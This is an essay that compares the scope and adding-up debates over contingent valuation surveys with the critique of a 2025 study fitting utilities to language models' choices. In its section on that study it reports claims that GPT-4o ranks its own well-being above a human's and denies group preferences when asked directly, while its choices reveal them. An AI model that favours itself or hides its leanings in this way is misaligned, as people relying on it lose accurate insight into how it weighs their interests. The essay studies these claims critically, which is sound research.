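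This approval depended partly on several goals that Arrow and colleagues thought even the best existing surveys had not adequately met. One was to remind respondents convincingly that a household paying for one programme has less to spend on everything else. They also criticised the Alaska survey for not testing how its photographs affected people, and for not checking thoroughly enough whether respondents believed what they were told about the Sound's recovery.

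The panel also thought that people might be better at comparing losses than at pricing them, because market researchers had found that surveys measured relative demand more accurately than absolute demand. It proposed that the government very carefully value a few standard spills, ranging from small to large. Respondents to later surveys could then say whether preventing a new spill was worth more or less than preventing one of these, instead of having to come up with a dollar figure from nothing.

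### When a small rise is reasonable

Suppose that a household lives among ten polluted lakes and would pay $40 to have one of them cleaned. A second clean lake is welcome but less urgent, and adds $20. A third adds $10, and so on, with each lake worth half as much as the one before. The total for n lakes is then

value of n lakes = $80 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

| Lakes cleaned | Total value | Added by the last lake |
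|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $40 |
| 2 | $60 | $20 |
| 4 | $75 | $5 |
| 10 | $79.92 | $0.08 |

This household values ten lakes at only twice as much as one, but its values are consistent and would even pass an adding-up test. A researcher comparing four lakes with ten would be looking for a difference of about $5. If answers varied as much as they did in the malls, she would need well over 10,000 people in each group to have a good chance of finding it.

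The example also produces an embedding effect. Any one of the lakes is worth $40 if it comes first and 8 cents if it comes tenth, because by then the household has nine substitutes. Income works in the same direction, since a household that has already paid for nine lakes has less money left for another. Carson shows that theory predicts this pattern whenever the goods are substitutes for each other and people want more of them as they get richer. (A lake and the only road to it are not substitutes, and the road may well be worth more once the lake is clean.)

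He therefore separates two results that critics had both called embedding. Respondents in Kahneman and Knetsch's telephone survey valued rescue equipment less when they reached it by dividing up a larger package. Theory allows that, and it shows very little about whether people notice amounts. A test for scope has to compare the values that separate groups give to the first good they hear of. In this survey the averages for those groups hardly differed, which still counts against the method.

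Market goods show order effects too, as in Randall and Hoehn's calculation for rice in the Dominican Republic. Carson and Czajkowski (2014) argue more generally, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, that economists now regard many of the supposed anomalies as consistent with standard theory, and that others are quirks of behaviour that also appear in data on what people actually do. Carson would expect order to matter especially for public goods, because a household can't adjust the amount it gets, as it can with groceries.

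The comparison with markets doesn't show that any particular survey answer is sound. A person might give a lower figure for the tenth lake because they have a consistent reason to pay less for it or because they have lost interest in the interview, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

Respondents may also value a different good from the one the researcher meant. Carson imagines a survey in which some people are told that buying a habitat will protect five endangered species and others are told that it will protect two. People in the second group may assume that the other three species live there too and will be saved anyway. They would then be paying for the same thing as the first group, so the two groups should offer the same amount on average.

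Larger programmes can also seem less likely to work. In a survey about horse farms in Kentucky, respondents valued preserving all of the farms less than preserving 75 percent of them. Richard Ready, the economist who ran the survey, thought respondents found complete preservation implausible, and Carson agrees. If people think one programme is twice as good as another but half as likely to happen, they may reasonably offer the same amount for both.

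These explanations are plausible, but a defender can find one for almost any flat result after seeing it. They are more convincing when the researcher has separate evidence of what respondents believed, or when a clearer questionnaire changes the result.

### Better questionnaires and Carson's count

Carson describes a case of the second kind, in which Douglas Krieger asked people in Michigan about programmes that would tell anglers which fish contained toxic chemicals. In his pilot survey, respondents valued a complete programme no more than a partial one. After he redesigned the questionnaire to make it easier to understand, a difference appeared. George Tolley and colleagues similarly found that respondents ignored fairly large differences in air quality until the researchers presented the programmes more clearly. These results count against the view of Diamond and Hausman, who expected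 little from better surveys because they thought respondents lacked the preferences that the surveys were trying to measure.

Carson also reanalysed the studies the critics relied on most. After trimming the most extreme answers from the bird study, he found that willingness to pay rose by about $8.50 for each additional percent of the flock saved, a statistically significant effect. But even the trimmed averages did not rise at every step, and he concedes that the study should probably count as evidence of scope insensitivity. He puts more emphasis on how it was conducted, as a quick survey of mostly young shoppers.

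Carson's objection to the wilderness study is statistical. The scope test that Diamond, Hausman and their colleagues used ignores which area is largest, so it can easily miss a steady rise in value with size. Carson and Nicholas Flores fitted a straight line to the answers about the three areas and found that value increased by about $59 for each additional million acres, with a p-value of about 0.01. But the line cannot hold over a much wider range. It would value all 57 areas in the study, roughly 13 million acres, at more than $700, while respondents who priced all 57 offered an average of $78.90. The reanalysis shows that people noticed size, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they gave it the right weight.

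Most of Carson's reply is a list of other surveys. Diamond and Hausman had written that the critics' studies were the only quantitative tests they knew of, but Carson found more than 30 studies since 1984 in which separate groups gave significantly different values for different amounts of a good. In 19 of them passive use was probably important, as in surveys about spotted owls, sea turtles and litter on distant beaches. Two of the strongest results came from large surveys that used personal interviews and extensive visual aids. He reported "only a handful" of studies without a clear effect, and he attributed most of these failures to small samples, poor questionnaires or hurried interviews.

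This refutes the claim that respondents can never tell a large programme from a small one, but the count is less useful for estimating how often surveys succeed. Six of the 31 entries are surveys Carson worked on, and two are his reanalyses of the critics' data. He set the threshold at p < 0.10, and a study could qualify even if some of its comparisons failed. In a few cases respondents did not value the largest programme more than the next largest, and in others the effect appeared with one form of question but not another.

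Carson also defends the internal scope tests that Kahneman had dismissed. In a survey about Mono Lake in California, Michael Hanemann asked people to value three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either. The third would have toppled many of the lake's tufa towers (pillars of limestone) and displaced some species. People who only wanted to look consistent would have offered much more for the third rise, so at least these respondents were paying attention to the effects of each rise.

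Pooled comparisons of many surveys also suggest that respondents take account of what they are asked to value. V. Kerry Smith and Laura Osborne compared estimates of the value of clearer air in national parks and found that they varied systematically with the size of the improvement. Carson and colleagues collected 616 comparisons, from 83 studies, between a survey estimate and an estimate based on behaviour, such as what people spend on travel or pay for houses. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98. If respondents had ignored the characteristics of the good, the two sets of estimates should not have been so closely correlated. But this comparison is possible only for goods that people use, so it gives at most indirect support to an estimate for something like a coast that the respondent will never visit.

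### How much response is enough?

A statistically significant difference can still be far too small. With enough respondents, a survey could detect that people would pay $81 for ten lakes and $80 for one. The panel had asked for adequate responsiveness, but nearly twenty years later Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) argued in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* that economists had been testing for statistical significance instead. William Desvousges, who had led the bird study, and his new co-authors reviewed the published scope tests and found that in the great majority they could not judge whether the response was large enough.

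The adequacy criteria could be applied to only three studies. Two of them, including the wilderness survey, failed. The third, a 2009 survey by David Chapman and colleagues, showed a statistically significant scope effect, but Desvousges, Mathews and Train calculated that the effect was too small for substitution or diminishing value to explain. In *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), Chapman, Bishop and colleagues replied that their critics had misread the programmes described in the survey, and that on a correct reading the criteria could not be applied to it, as with many other studies. This reply removes the most damaging example, but it does not show that the survey's response to scope was adequate.

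The 2012 review also gave a very different count from Carson's. A little over a third of the studies passed the ordinary scope test, and the rest failed or gave mixed results. The economist John Whitehead, a defender of the method who wrote several of the studies, objects to how the review sorted them. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, recalls that he and his co-authors first analysed one survey in several ways, some of which showed a scope effect and some of which didn't. A referee called this "nonsense", so they published a single analysis that passed, and the review counted the study as a pass. Another of his papers reported the full range of analyses, and the review counted it as mixed.

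His story makes both counts look doubtful. As Whitehead complains, candid authors can turn a pass into a mixed result by reporting more of their work. But his story also suggests that some published passes would look weaker if readers could see the unreported analyses.

The panel's own members had tried to clear up the word "adequate". According to Whitehead, Arrow and his colleagues wrote in 1994 that "plausible" would have been a better term, and that the size of the response mattered as well as its statistical significance. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, proposed to measure that size by the scope elasticity of willingness to pay. This is roughly the percentage by which value rises when the amount of the good rises by 1 percent. For two amounts Q₁ and Q₂ with average values W₁ and W₂, one way to calculate it is

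scope elasticity = ln(W₂/W₁) / ln(Q₂/Q₁).

An elasticity of 0 means the amount has no effect on value, and an elasticity of 1 means value rises in proportion to the amount. The formula gives these results for the invented lakes and for three comparisons from the critics' studies.

| Comparison | Increase in amount | Average value | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented household, one lake and ten | 10 times | $40 to $80 | 0.30 |
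| Birds, mall questionnaire | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
| Birds, respondents thinking aloud | 100 times | $84 to $122 | 0.08 |
| Wilderness, Selway-Bitterroot and all 57 areas | About 10 times | $28.54 to $78.90 | 0.44 |

Whitehead simulated the elasticities that simple valuation formulas would produce, and found that estimates from several real surveys fell within the simulated range. Researchers can calculate the elasticity from any ordinary scope test, without recruiting more groups. Anders Dugstad and colleagues have since applied it to discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between packages that differ in several features and in cost.

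Elasticity can't show that the answers fit together. The two wilderness figures have the highest elasticity in the table but looked poor by the adding-up standard. The range of elasticities counted as plausible also needs an independent justification. If it comes from the formulas that economists happen to use, many different elasticities will seem plausible, including some from respondents who gave the amount little thought.

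Desvousges, Mathews and Train preferred the adding-up test for this reason, as Diamond and Hausman had before them. Defenders say that the test requires its own assumptions. Carson cites work by Smith and Osborne and by Hanemann, which showed that Diamond's version of the test for the bird study in effect assumed that people are indifferent between saving a bird from oil and adding one to the flock in some other way. Someone who objects to companies leaving oil where birds will land in it would not see the two as equal, so her answers could fail his test without being inconsistent.

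### The second oil spill

The argument revived after April 2010, when a blowout on BP's *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig released oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Whitehead consulted for the State of Florida on its damages claim. He writes that BP funded Desvousges, Mathews and Train to discredit contingent valuation, though their 2012 review arose from a different case. Both sides again had financial ties to the outcome. The government's national survey, which Richard Bishop and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2017, estimated the public's loss at $17.2 billion.

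Estimates from behaviour were not necessarily more stable. Whitehead and three colleagues used data on fishing trips to estimate the recreational losses from the spill, and first published a figure of $585 million. Kenneth Train telephoned Whitehead's three colleagues about problems he thought serious enough for a retraction. The four declined to withdraw the paper but published a correction with a best estimate of $78 million. They said the main fault was an oversimplified rule for scaling up from individual trips to the total. A method that starts from real trips can therefore also be wrong by a factor of more than seven, although in this case a critic could check the estimate against records of behaviour.

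Desvousges, Mathews and Train published a new adding-up test in 2015, on programmes to improve rivers and lakes. They estimated willingness to pay without assuming a particular curve, and found that the values of the parts did not add up to the value of the whole. Daniel McFadden and Train included the test in *Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, a book of criticism they edited in 2017. Whitehead objected that the data were poor, that the survey did not carry out the test properly, and that other statistical methods did not support the result. His comment appeared in 2020, along with a reply in which the three economists listed twelve mistakes in his comment.

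Whitehead admits to one of them. He concluded that the value of the whole and the sum of the parts did not differ significantly because their confidence intervals overlapped. But two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. For example, if two independent estimates are $100 and $130, each with a standard error of $10, their 95 percent intervals overlap, running from about $80 to $120 and from about $110 to $150. The difference is $30 and its standard error is √(10² + 10²), or about $14, so the difference is more than twice its standard error and is significant.

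While correcting this, Whitehead found a second mistake of his own. Median willingness to pay in the logit model is α/β, where β is the effect of price on the vote. If the survey measures β poorly, some of the values consistent with the data are close to zero, and dividing by them gives very large estimates. The uncertainty is therefore skewed towards high values, but he had used symmetrical intervals. When he simulated the uncertainty instead, the interval for the whole became so wide that it included the sum of the parts. He concludes that his original criticism stands.

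His new calculation supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. If the interval for the whole is that wide, the survey results are consistent with answers that add up, but also with a large failure to add up. Desvousges, Mathews and Train could then no longer use the survey as evidence against the method, but its defenders could not use it as evidence for the method either. Economists still disagree about how much an adding-up test should count. Bishop returned to that question in a 2021 paper with Kevin Boyle, who had helped run the bird study thirty years earlier.

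## The dispute over whether language models have the utilities fitted to them

In a February 2025 paper, Mazeika and colleagues reported answers they had collected from 23 language models. The more capable models ranked hundreds of unrelated outcomes with few contradictions, so the complaint that critics made about contingent valuation surveys, that the answers were inconsistent, has little force here. The researchers concluded that the models had acquired values, some of them alarming. Sceptics mostly accepted that the answers were consistent but doubted that this showed what a model would do if lives depended on it.

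### The evidence for coherent values

One check is to count cycles, in which a respondent chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. A respondent who chose by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples on average, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and made up less than 1 percent of triples for the largest models.

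As another check, the researchers fitted utilities for their 500 outcomes to a model's choices on just under 9,000 pairs, then used those utilities to predict its choices on pairs they had held back. Accuracy was higher for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (the correlation was 0.76).

The newest version of the paper, from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, adds a comparison with a random respondent, which shows that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, does not answer at random. Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities fitted to GPT-4o predicted 92.0 percent of the held-back choices, against 50.3 percent for the random respondent. GPT-4o also chose the same outcome in an average of 90.3 percent of its answers on each pair. The random respondent averaged 58.7 percent, which is above 50 only because twenty coin tosses rarely split exactly ten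 and ten.

Two further results suggest that the models have more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. If a chooser weighs outcomes by their probability, an even chance of $100 or nothing should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. More capable models came closer to this. The researchers also trained a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it processed the text. The formula did little better than chance on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion it was nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities.

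Mazeika and colleagues then varied how they presented the questions to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded "Which option do you prefer?", and replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue. They also placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly with one another.

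This makes it unlikely that the overall ranking depends on a quirk of the prompt, but a high correlation is weak evidence about any particular trade-off. Suppose five outcomes, ranging from an asteroid strike to the rescue of ten people, have these invented utilities under two phrasings.

| Outcome | First phrasing | Second phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid devastates the Earth | −3.0 | −3.0 |
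| You receive a coffee mug | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| You receive $5,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ten Americans are saved | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Ten Japanese people are saved | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The correlation between the columns is 0.998, yet the preference for saving Japanese people has disappeared. The asteroid and the mug account for most of the variation, so a change in how the two groups compare barely affects the correlation.

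The paper drew attention because of its comparisons between groups of people. From the fitted utilities, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Lives in Nigeria and Pakistan had the highest fitted values among the eleven countries they compared. They also reported that GPT-4o put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly, and the researchers took this as a sign that only large-scale analysis can uncover such values.

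In the conference version, the exchange rates moved from the main text to an appendix, but the claim about ten American lives remains. Mazeika and colleagues also added a limitation. Each outcome describes a change from an existing state of the world, but the prompt doesn't specify that state, so each model may assume a different one. For example, a model that assumes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to news of a cure. The researchers say they found little distortion in practice and present the problem mainly as an obstacle to comparing models.

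### From a fitted curve to a willingness to trade

Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" about ten American lives for one Japanese life. One critic asked what behavior to expect if that were true. GPT-4o might advise a commander to sacrifice nine American soldiers to save one Japanese soldier. When comparing charities, it might count each Japanese life saved as ten American ones. If it ran a company, it might tolerate ten times as many workplace deaths among American employees as among Japanese ones. Researchers could test any of these by placing the model in a simulation of the situation and changing only the nationalities.

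The ten-to-one rate comes from a longer chain of inference, through the fitted utilities and the logarithmic curve for each country. The rate could come out at ten even if GPT-4o had never faced a choice between ten Americans and one Japanese person. The critic thought he could learn very little from the rate about what the model would do as an adviser or a manager.

Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that the curves fit the utilities very closely and that his team had left out the cases where they did not. He added that other phrasings of the question had given very similar results. These points help to show that the curves summarize the answers fairly, but they don't address the critic's objection, which would hold even if the curves fit perfectly.

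Mazeika's better reply was an analogy with a man who says he hates people from a certain country. Most of us would find this worrying without waiting for proof that he would hurt one of them. That is a good reason to study a model's stated leanings, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's. The remark reveals the man's attitude, but nobody would use it to calculate how many foreigners he would let die to save one of his neighbours. Kahneman and his colleagues had made the same distinction between people's concern for birds and a price for them.

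### Saying what happens to the people not saved

In one comparison using the standard prompt, option A is that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness and option B is that 500 Muslims are. The prompt does not specify what happens to the Muslims if the model picks A. A critic who reran several of the experiments with the researchers' published code suspected that models were treating the options as two pieces of news and picking the more welcome one.

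The critic first became suspicious on finding that GPT-4o-mini had a 68 percent chance of choosing $30 (option B) over saving one Muslim from terminal illness (option A). When the critic asked why, the model replied that the money was a tangible benefit and the rescue came with too little context, without mentioning that the person would otherwise die.

This example is weaker than it looks. Mazeika tried the same prompt and found that GPT-4o-mini nearly always chose to save the life. When the critic repeated it, the model sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the life by about 90 to 10. Mazeika also pointed out that models tend to make up reasons for a choice afterwards, and that sums of money ranked near the bottom anyway. The critic did not dispute the ranking and had used the model's answer only to introduce a broader test.

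For that test, the critic rewrote every option to include the fate of the other group. Option A became, in effect, "600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die", and option B became "500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die". If the model was already choosing who lives in the original question, the new wording only makes that choice more explicit, and the exchange rates should barely change. The table gives the value of one life in each group relative to a Japanese or an atheist life, as implied by GPT-4o's answers.

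| Group | Original wording | Fate of both groups stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslims | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Atheists | 1 | 1 |
| Christians | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With the original wording, about 6.2 American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, and the rewording reduced this to about 1.7. The exchange rate between Christians and atheists fell from about 5.9 to about 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, where equal value is zero, the rewording removed roughly 70 percent of the gap between Japan and the United States and 80 percent of the gap between Christians and atheists. The groups stayed in the same order, but the critic wasn't sure that the remaining gap between Christians and atheists was more than noise.

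The NOAA panel had similarly recommended that interviewers surveying people remind them of the other things their money could buy. A respondent who forgets what she is giving up hasn't made a trade, so there is a good case for preferring the reworded question if the aim is to measure trades.

But the lower rates aren't necessarily the model's true ones. Developers train chatbots to treat people equally, and explicitly mentioning deaths may make that training more relevant. Each option in the new version also names both groups. If GPT-4o tends to pick text that mentions Nigeria, that tendency will affect its choices less when both options mention Nigeria. The rerun shows that the rates depend heavily on wording, but not which wording, if any, gives the right answer.

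The claim that GPT-4o is selfish may also depend on wording. In a small experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the critic found that the model valued extra years of healthy life most when they went to "you", much less when they went to "you" described as an AI assistant based on GPT-4, and less still when they went to such an assistant without the word "you". If the model valued itself as an AI, the label should not make so much difference. It may be answering the plain "you" much as a person would.

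### States of the world or choices between lives

Mazeika answered that his team had never meant the two options to be mutually exclusive. The model's task is to compare two states of the world, inferring each from a piece of information and judging it against an assumed starting point. A prompt that also says the other group dies describes a different state of the world, so he would not expect exactly the same utilities. He agreed that the paper should have been clearer about this.

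The reply explains the rerun's result but undermines the paper's most quoted sentence, which is about trading lives. Trading ten lives for one means giving up the ten, and if both groups could be saved, preferring to hear about one doesn't show a willingness to sacrifice the other. Later in the same exchange, Mazeika argued that a prompt about people "who would otherwise die" makes clear that only one group can be saved. On that interpretation the sentence about trading makes sense, but then the rewording added nothing new and should not have cut the rate from 6.2 to 1.7. He had said earlier that adding "who would otherwise die" made little difference to the size of the utilities. The critic doubted that the published figures came from prompts with that phrase, since the released code appeared to load results from prompts without it.

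Rating news, rather than choosing whom to save, can produce unequal exchange rates between lives even when every life counts the same. Suppose saving a life is worth 10 units, and the news is that a doctor has cured someone of malaria. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so the news from there contains no bad surprise and is worth 10. The same news from the United States suggests that malaria may be spreading there, which might be worth −8, so the news as a whole is worth 2. An analyst who read these figures as the value of lives would conclude that one Nigerian life is worth five American ones.

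Mazeika objected that his prompts mention "terminal illness", which is common everywhere, so they reveal nothing surprising about any country. The critic had chosen malaria as an extreme case and thought that a milder version of the problem remained. Mazeika's argument is stronger here, and the results for religion support it. A reader would probably learn little about the world from hearing that some Christians, rather than atheists, had a terminal illness, yet the rewording shrank the religious gap even more than the national one. The wording clearly matters, but probably not mainly because of how surprising the news is.

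### When a model always picks the same letter

Models also tend to pick an option because of its position. When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it often answers A whichever order the options come in, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answers B. Pooling the answers from both orders turns either tendency into an even split. Mazeika et al. argue that an even split is the correct reading, because always answering A is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose.

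Mazeika and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence. First, utilities fitted to the pooled answers predict held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without pooling. Second, the habit of answering A disappears when one option improves relative to the other. They report that GPT-4o always answers A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but takes the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The critic who had done the rerun found the argument persuasive.

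It does show that a position habit can exist alongside real preferences. It doesn't show that the model is indifferent whenever the habit wins. Suppose instead that a model has a genuine preference for x over y of size d, and that a fixed pull of size b draws it towards whichever option comes first. In the units of Thurstone's model, with a combined spread of 1,

P(x when listed first) = Φ(d + b) and P(x when listed second) = Φ(d − b).

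The pooled probability is the average of the two. With b = 2, the formulas give these results.

| True difference d | x chosen when first | x chosen when second | Pooled | Difference that the pooled figure implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 7% | 53% | 0.08 |
| 1 | almost 100% | 16% | 58% | 0.20 |
| 3 | almost 100% | 84% | 92% | 1.41 |

A model with a real difference of 0.5 looks almost indifferent after pooling. It would also fit the evidence about the car, since a large enough change in the money overcomes the pull. Pooling would also improve the predictions, because it cancels most of the pull whether or not the model is indifferent.

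The distinction hardly matters for a ranking, because the pooled figure is above 50 percent whenever x is truly better. But pooling changes the distances between utilities. A true difference of 3 is six times as large as one of 0.5, but after pooling it looks about eighteen times as large. Searching directly for the numbers of people at which the choices split evenly would avoid this distortion, but drawing a curve through fitted utilities may not, because the curve's slope depends on those distances.

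Position habits are less common in larger models, so the distortion may be small for most of GPT-4o's choices. But they persist in close comparisons, which the pair-selection algorithm is designed to choose.

### Answers given after reasoning

Mazeika also wrote that letting a model reason before it answers brings the exchange rates much closer to one, a result that helps the sceptics as much as it helps him. He compared answers given without and with reasoning to people's quick and considered judgements, and said that how good a state of the world seems to a model depends on how much computation it can use on the question. He gave no figures in that reply.

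If he is right, the rates of ten to one describe what GPT-4o does when it has to reply at once with a single letter. That is still worth knowing, since people use quick answers too. But anyone who quotes such a rate has to specify how the model produced it, just as Carson insisted on separating a ten-minute questionnaire from a long interview. A rate near one doesn't prove that reasoning uncovers a deeper value either. The model may have worked out what follows from its values, or it may have recognised a question about discrimination and given the answer its training rewards.

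Mazeika conceded that "there isn't a single utility function in the models". He described the fitted utilities as numbers that explain a model's choices well, not as the one true set. This position is more modest than the claim, in both versions of the paper's abstract, that value systems "have already emerged in AIs".

### Three readings of a fitted utility

A fitted utility could measure a value that the model already has and would apply however a researcher asked. Or the question could help create the value, so that different wording leads the model to weigh different considerations. Or the model may have no such value and only respond to text in a regular way.

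The positions in this dispute have counterparts in the older one over contingent valuation. The formula for willingness to pay assumes that a household already has a value for a stretch of coast before the interviewer asks about it. Psychologists of judgement have found that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Diamond and Hausman thought that many respondents had no preference to report and answered anyway.

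Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw similar distinctions among the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. Some ratings express genuine preferences, some express preferences constructed on the spot, and some are "non-attitudes", given by people with no real opinion. They add a category for faults in the questionnaire. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They also point out that random-utility models, such as Thurstone's, do not separate non-attitudes from the other kinds, because any of them can produce the same percentage of choices.

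One way to detect a non-attitude in a person is to ask the same question again later. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic 1964 study in which many respondents gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political questions at different times. Non-attitudes are harder to detect this way in a language model, because its parameters don't change between sessions and even a meaningless habit will still be there in six months.

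Coherent answers don't show that a respondent has the utilities fitted to them. A respondent who always picked the outcome whose description came later in the alphabet would have an answer for every pair, never produce a cycle, and be perfectly predictable. But the utilities fitted to its answers would reflect only alphabetical order and would have nothing to do with the value of kayaks, elections or human lives.

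The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* rule out an alphabetical rule, since translation into Arabic or Korean would scramble the order, but they cannot rule out a rule that depends on meaning. A respondent who picked whichever outcome people usually write about more warmly would give similar answers in every language, and might rate a 50% chance of $100 somewhere between $100 and nothing. A formula could probably also recover that warmth from a large model's internal activity. Such a rule would also explain why different models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues themselves attribute to overlapping training text.

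Fitted utilities need not belong to the model that produces them, as an experiment in the same paper shows. The researchers had one Llama model answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The Llama model itself cannot plausibly hold all these values at once. The utilities fitted to a chatbot's ordinary answers may likewise belong to the assistant character that its developers trained it to play, although that character matters more than one adopted for an experiment because the model plays it in nearly every conversation.

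| Reading | Answers in one format | When the wording changes but the outcomes do not |
|---|---|---|
| The model has fixed values | Coherent | Exchange rates stay the same |
| The question helps to create the values | Coherent | Rates move when the wording draws attention to new considerations |
| The model has regular answers but no values | Coherent | Rates may move with any change in the text |

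All three readings predict coherent answers within one format, so even a perfect fit would not favour one over the others. The fit does rule out random answering and any respondent whose choices change too much from pair to pair to form a ranking.

The rewording experiment is more informative because it compares two formats. The exchange rates changed with the wording, which suggests they are not fixed, unless Mazeika is right that the new wording describes different outcomes. The order of the groups stayed the same, which is compatible with a stable leaning towards some groups but no definite exchange rate between them. The evidence for a stable order is thin, since it consists of two sets of three groups that the critic presented as examples.

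Choosing between the other two readings is harder. Typing errors and translations, which give a model nothing new to consider, left the utilities almost unchanged, while a sentence about who dies changed the exchange rates a great deal. These results are hard to compare because the first is a correlation across all the outcomes and the second is a rate between two groups. As the asteroid example shows, the correlation can stay high while the rate collapses. The results therefore give less support than they seem to for the reading that the question helps to create the values. A fair comparison would calculate the rate between American and Japanese lives separately for each language and each phrasing.

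## Crux one: do the answers of language models respond to how much is at stake?

Mall shoppers offered almost the same sum for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, which is the critics' best-known evidence against contingent valuation. Utilities fitted to language models seem to do better, since they generally rise with the number of lives or animals in an outcome. But how steeply they rise matters, because a weaker response to number makes the exchange rate between two groups larger.

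### How two curves make one rate

Take two of the curves U(N) = a ln N + b that Mazeika and colleagues fit, one for American lives saved and one for Japanese lives saved, and suppose for now that both have the same slope a. Then N Americans have the same utility as M Japanese people when

a ln N + b(US) = a ln M + b(Japan).

Solving for the ratio gives

N/M = exp((b(Japan) − b(US)) / a).

The gap between the two b's is the extra utility the model gives to the Japanese group when the numbers are equal. The slope a measures how strongly the model's utility responds to number. The exchange rate is the exponential of the ratio of the gap to the slope, so it is very sensitive to both.

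If the gap is 1.15 and the combined spread in Thurstone's formula is 1, the model picks 100 Japanese people over 100 Americans about 87 percent of the time. The table keeps that gap and changes only the slope. The gap and the slopes are invented, so the rates are not estimates for GPT-4o or any other model.

| Slope a | How often the model picks 200 Americans over 100 | Americans per Japanese person |
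|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | About 3 |
| 0.5 | 64% | About 10 |
| 0.25 | 57% | About 100 |

All three models favour the Japanese group equally strongly. The last has a rate of 100 to one only because doubling the number of people saved barely affects its choices. If the number had no effect, the slope would be zero and even the slightest preference between the groups would produce an infinite rate. So a rate of ten to one could come from a strong bias in a model whose choices depend heavily on the number saved, or from a mild bias in one whose choices hardly depend on it.

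The same arithmetic gives absurd results for the mall survey. The shoppers offered $80 for the smallest programme and $8 more for a hundred times as many birds, so on a logarithmic curve each extra $4 corresponds to ten times as many birds. If another group had offered $84 to save 2,000 swans, an analyst could have concluded that one swan was worth ten ordinary waterfowl, even though a $4 difference would have been well within the survey's margin of error.

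Changing the scale of the utilities doesn't help, since doubling them all doubles both the gap and the slope. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about exchange rates between money, environmental benefits and equal pay-offs. It summarises those rates by their medians because they are skewed and have no upper limit. In the table's middle row, an error of 0.1 in the slope would move the rate from 10 to about 7 or 18, depending on its direction.

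Median willingness to pay has the same weakness when a survey measures the effect of price poorly. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), an audit of choice experiments that use language models as respondents, sensibly treats willingness to pay as undefined unless a higher price makes an option less attractive by at least twice the standard error. Researchers could likewise decline to report an exchange rate when the slope is not clearly above zero.

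The formula also allows two explanations for why stating the fate of both groups cut GPT-4o's rate between American and Japanese lives from 6.2 to 1.7. The new wording may have weakened the preference between countries, or it may have made the numbers count for more. If the gap had stayed the same, a slope 3.4 times as steep would have produced the whole fall. That is quite possible, because each reworded option contained both numbers. Telling which had changed would require the fitted slopes and gaps for each wording.

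### When the slopes differ

With unequal slopes there is no longer a single rate. The ratio becomes

N/M = exp((b(Japan) − b(US)) / a(US)) × M^(a(Japan)/a(US) − 1),

which depends on how many people are at stake. Here is another invented example, with the same gap of 1.15, a slope of 0.5 for Americans and a slope of 0.4 for Japanese people.

| Japanese people saved | Americans with the same utility | Americans per Japanese person |
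|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | About 400 | 4 |
| 1,000 | About 2,500 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | About 630,000 | 0.63 |

Quoted alone, the first row would suggest that the model undervalues Americans, and the last row would suggest the opposite. The rate also depends on the direction of the comparison. One Japanese person has the same utility as 10 Americans, but starting from one American gives 0.056 Japanese people, which implies a rate of about 18 Americans per Japanese person. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into one reciprocal rate, which hides any such disagreement.

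Slopes can differ a great deal in practice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) lists the outcomes with the highest and lowest fitted utilities for several models. In one model, saving one human has a utility of 2.15 and saving two has 2.71, while saving one cockroach has −2.49 and saving 60 has −1.94. A second human therefore adds about as much utility as 59 more cockroaches. A logarithmic curve through the two cockroach figures reaches the utility of saving one human at about a quadrillion cockroaches. Nobody published that exchange rate, and two points are a poor basis for a curve, but the exercise shows that extrapolating from a shallow slope can produce extreme rates.

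### Three explanations of a logarithmic curve

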